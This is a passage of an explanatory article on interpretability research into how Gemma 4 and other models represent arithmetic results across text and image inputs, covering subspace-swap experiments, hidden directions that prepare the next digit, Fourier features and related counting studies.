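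The scale was about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the opposite direction. The product of these figures would be 1 if they measured only the difference in length, but it is about 0.83 because a least-squares fit shrinks the scale in both directions when the match is imperfect. After correction for this shrinkage, a change of number in an image is about 71% as long as the same change in text. Juan and colleagues suggest that this difference in length may help explain why direct reuse works better from images to text than from text to images.

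The maps are also consistent with each other. A map from text addition to image subtraction can be fitted directly or made by combining a map that changes the format with one that changes the operation. Across the four transfers that change both, direct maps recovered 80.7% of the effect and combined maps recovered 79.9%. If each map only happened to fit its own pair of conditions, combining them should lose more of the effect.

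### Nine readout directions and thirteen hidden ones

To check whether the match comes only from preparing to output the same digit, Juan and colleagues divided each causal subspace into two parts. The first has nine dimensions and contains all of the subspace's overlap with the nine readout directions for digits. The second has 13 dimensions and is orthogonal to those directions, so it does not directly affect which current digit the model chooses.

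Such a division is always possible, because requiring nine readout coordinates to be zero puts nine conditions on 22 coordinates and leaves 13 free. Hidden directions would therefore exist in any case, though their content could be a discovery.

The nine-dimensional part also contains more than the readout. About 10% of the squared length of the 22 basis vectors lies along the readout directions. Nine of the vectors account for all of this, but it makes up only about a quarter of their squared length. Even so, the swaps depend on this small share. When the researchers removed the readout directions from the subspace, swaps produced the donor's answer in less than 1% of cases, compared with 34 to 79% when they removed nine random directions instead.

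The 13 hidden dimensions contain the number, but swapping only them produced the complete donor answer in 3 to 6% of cases. Juan and colleagues fitted rotations between the hidden parts of different conditions using 80 of the 100 possible results. For the other 20, they rotated the average state from one condition into another and looked for the nearest match. This identified the correct number in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5.2% after shuffling.

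The hidden directions must contain more than the last digit, because a code for the last digit alone would allow a success rate of only about 45%, with roughly two of the 20 candidates sharing each ending. This information also exists elsewhere, since random 13-dimensional subspaces outside the readout directions reached 38.3%.

The researchers also replaced the twelve separate maps between conditions with four orientations relative to a common frame, which worked about as well (74.8%, against 73.4% for separate maps in the same comparison). When they left out one pair of conditions, the missing map predicted from the common frame still identified 71.1% of the results.

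### Changing 52 to 57 one digit later

If the hidden directions contain the result but barely affect the digit the model is writing, they might matter for the next one. To test this, Juan and colleagues combined two donors, with results such as 52 and 57:

new state = h_b + D(h₅₂ − h_b) + H(h₅₇ − h_b)

The vector h_b is the state for the base problem, for example 17 + 14 = 31. D keeps only the nine-dimensional part of a change, and H keeps only the hidden part. Both donors begin with 5, so they share the first digit the model has to write and differ only in the second.

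The model wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in 3.7%. When both parts came from 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. The probability of the first digit was nearly the same in both conditions (0.965 and 0.963). In a separate test, the researchers supplied the 5 and looked only at what the model predicted next. Its top prediction was the second digit of the hidden donor, here 7, in 77.6% of cases.

The intervention changes the state only at the position before the 5, but attention heads can read the altered information from that position when the model processes the 5. In the second pass, the effect of the swap barely aligned with the readout directions at layer 44 but clearly aligned with them by layer 45. The model had therefore prepared the second digit before writing the first, in directions that the first digit didn't depend on.

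Juan and colleagues' description of the hidden part as a store of the whole number is less certain. When the two donors differed in both digits, as 52 and 67 do, the model wrote a mixture such as 57 in 51.6% of cases. The first digit usually followed the nine-dimensional part, and the last digit followed the hidden part more often than not. An unrelated number in the hidden directions also contributed its last digit about half the time. The matching experiment shows that these directions contain more than a last digit, but the swaps show only that the model uses them for the last digit.

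The same geometry appears when the model only has to repeat a number such as 43. Its hidden coordinates in this task matched those from calculations in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for matches between two sets of calculations. Juan and colleagues therefore cautiously interpret the hidden state as a number the model is preparing to produce.

The four conditions may share a plan for writing two digits, which would be a more modest explanation than the abstract concept of number that the paper's abstract describes. Removing the readout directions shows that preparation for the first digit can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out preparation for the second. Questions that depend on the result without asking the model to write it, such as whether 17 + 35 is greater than 50, would help to separate the two explanations. If the hidden directions also influenced the yes-or-no answer,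 they would contain more than a plan for writing the digits.

Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation that moves the model's representation of each result in text addition to that of the next number, from 52 to 53 for example. The same rotation found the next number in 65 to 70% of cases in all four conditions. But when they applied it while the model was answering, the model wrote the next number in only 9.5% of cases. The rotation captures a real regularity in how the model represents numbers, but this doesn't show that the model counts by rotating.

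### Why Fourier directions do less in Gemma 4

Juan and colleagues also asked how much of the effect comes from Fourier features. They ranked the directions of a causal subspace by their alignment with these features and swapped only the best-aligned ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the top eleven directions recovered 84% of the full effect. In Gemma 4, swapping the top eleven recovered 23% and swapping the remaining eleven recovered 7%, so most of the effect appeared only when both groups were swapped together. Directly changing the Fourier coordinates made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but in only about 5% in Gemma.

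The researchers didn't test why the models differ. The difference may be partly due to the size of the causal subspace, which has 16 dimensions in Llama and 22 in Gemma, so eleven directions make up 69% of the subspace in Llama but only 50% in Gemma.

Tokenization probably matters too. Llama writes 52 as one token, so a swap only has to change one token. Gemma writes each digit as a separate token, so a swap has to get both right, and the experiment with 52 and 57 shows that the two digits depend on different directions. A swap that includes only some of the directions for each digit will often get at least one digit wrong, which would explain why neither half of Gemma's subspace works well alone.

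Fourier features may also be less suitable for choosing a first digit, which Gemma has to do but Llama doesn't. On the circle with period 100, 49 and 50 are only 3.6° apart but begin with different digits, while 50 and 59 are 32.4° apart and begin with the same one.

The addition experiments by Fu and colleagues also suggest that tokenization plays a role, although they examined embeddings rather than late layers. Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 also differ in size, training data and ability to process images, any of which could contribute. Separating these causes would require models that differ only in their tokenizers.

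Even in Llama, the eleven directions are only loosely related to Fourier features. The average squared cosine between the two is 13%, or an angle of about 69°. In Gemma it is 2.6%, or about 81°. The 84% therefore doesn't mean that Fourier features alone account for most of Llama's answer. The direct changes to the Fourier coordinates are better evidence that Llama uses them.

### One late layer and one replication

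Juan and colleagues took most of their measurements at layer 43, where the model is close to writing its answer, but the result becomes much easier to read around layer 35. They don't report whether text and images already differ by a rotation at layer 35, or whether the formats become more alike between layers 35 and 43. The comparison also covers only problems that the model solved in both formats.

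The numbers stop at 99, so there is never more than one digit left to prepare. Testing longer answers, such as 52,714, would show whether the hidden directions can hold several digits at once or only the next one. The researchers left multiplication out of the main comparison because, even with smaller operands, swaps of the product were less successful and the relevant directions changed with depth.

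The researchers repeated part of the study with Ministral 3 14B, from the French company Mistral. Its causal subspaces were much less effective, producing the donor's answer in 30 to 40% of cases, but the hidden part again matched well across formats and operations. A swap like the one with 52 and 57 made the second donor's last digit the top prediction in 38.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% without the mismatch, and hardly affected the first digit. They did not repeat the comparison between direct reuse and rotation, so the figures of 53.2% and 91.4% come from Gemma 4 alone.

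Other work suggests that models process text and images more differently at earlier stages. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the attention heads and neurons that three older models need for five tasks, including sums such as 56 + 14, when the input is text and when it is an image. On average, the two formats shared only 18% of these components. After a correction for chance, the overlap was close to zero at the positions of the image or text, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token.

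Different components can still perform the same function. When the researchers swapped the components for the question or the last token between formats, the circuits worked nearly as well. Swapping the components that process the image or text itself made the circuits perform much worse. Image states resembled text states only in later layers, and copying the later image states back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the formats. The close geometric match at Gemma 4's layer 43 may therefore result from this late convergence, and it is weak evidence of how the model represents 17 and 35 while it is still processing the image.

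### Written numbers and visible quantities

The model can read 17 and 35 as numerals in Juan and colleagues' images, whereas it would have to recognise a quantity if shown 17 dots or three raised fingers. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined such cases in 46 image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors. They compared the change from 2 to 3 in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres.

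Within each kind of image, every encoder had a detectable direction for this change. Directions from different kinds of image agreed better than chance in only 46.9% of tests. Agreement was more common in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, but it was still weak. The average cosine was 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image and 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds. These results count against shared directions but can't show whether the geometry is shared, because a rotation can map any single direction onto any other. Testing for shared geometry would require several numbers in each kind of image.

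In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones on a Go board and up to 99 characters in a text. It counted both perfectly within those limits. With 50 or more stones it was always wrong, although it could write the same numbers when counting characters. The researchers conclude that such models learn separate number spaces for images and text, which they call fractured magnitude.

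Their probe could still detect the stones on boards with up to 120 of them. But it classified each position separately and the researchers then added up the results, so this shows that the model could see the stones, not that it had represented their number. Better evidence comes from a task in which the model only had to judge whether a board and a text contained the same number of items. For much of the range from 50 to 99, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be hard to explain if the two number spaces were completely separate. The model apparently had some way of comparing the two quantities, even though it couldn't convert the number of stones into a written answer.
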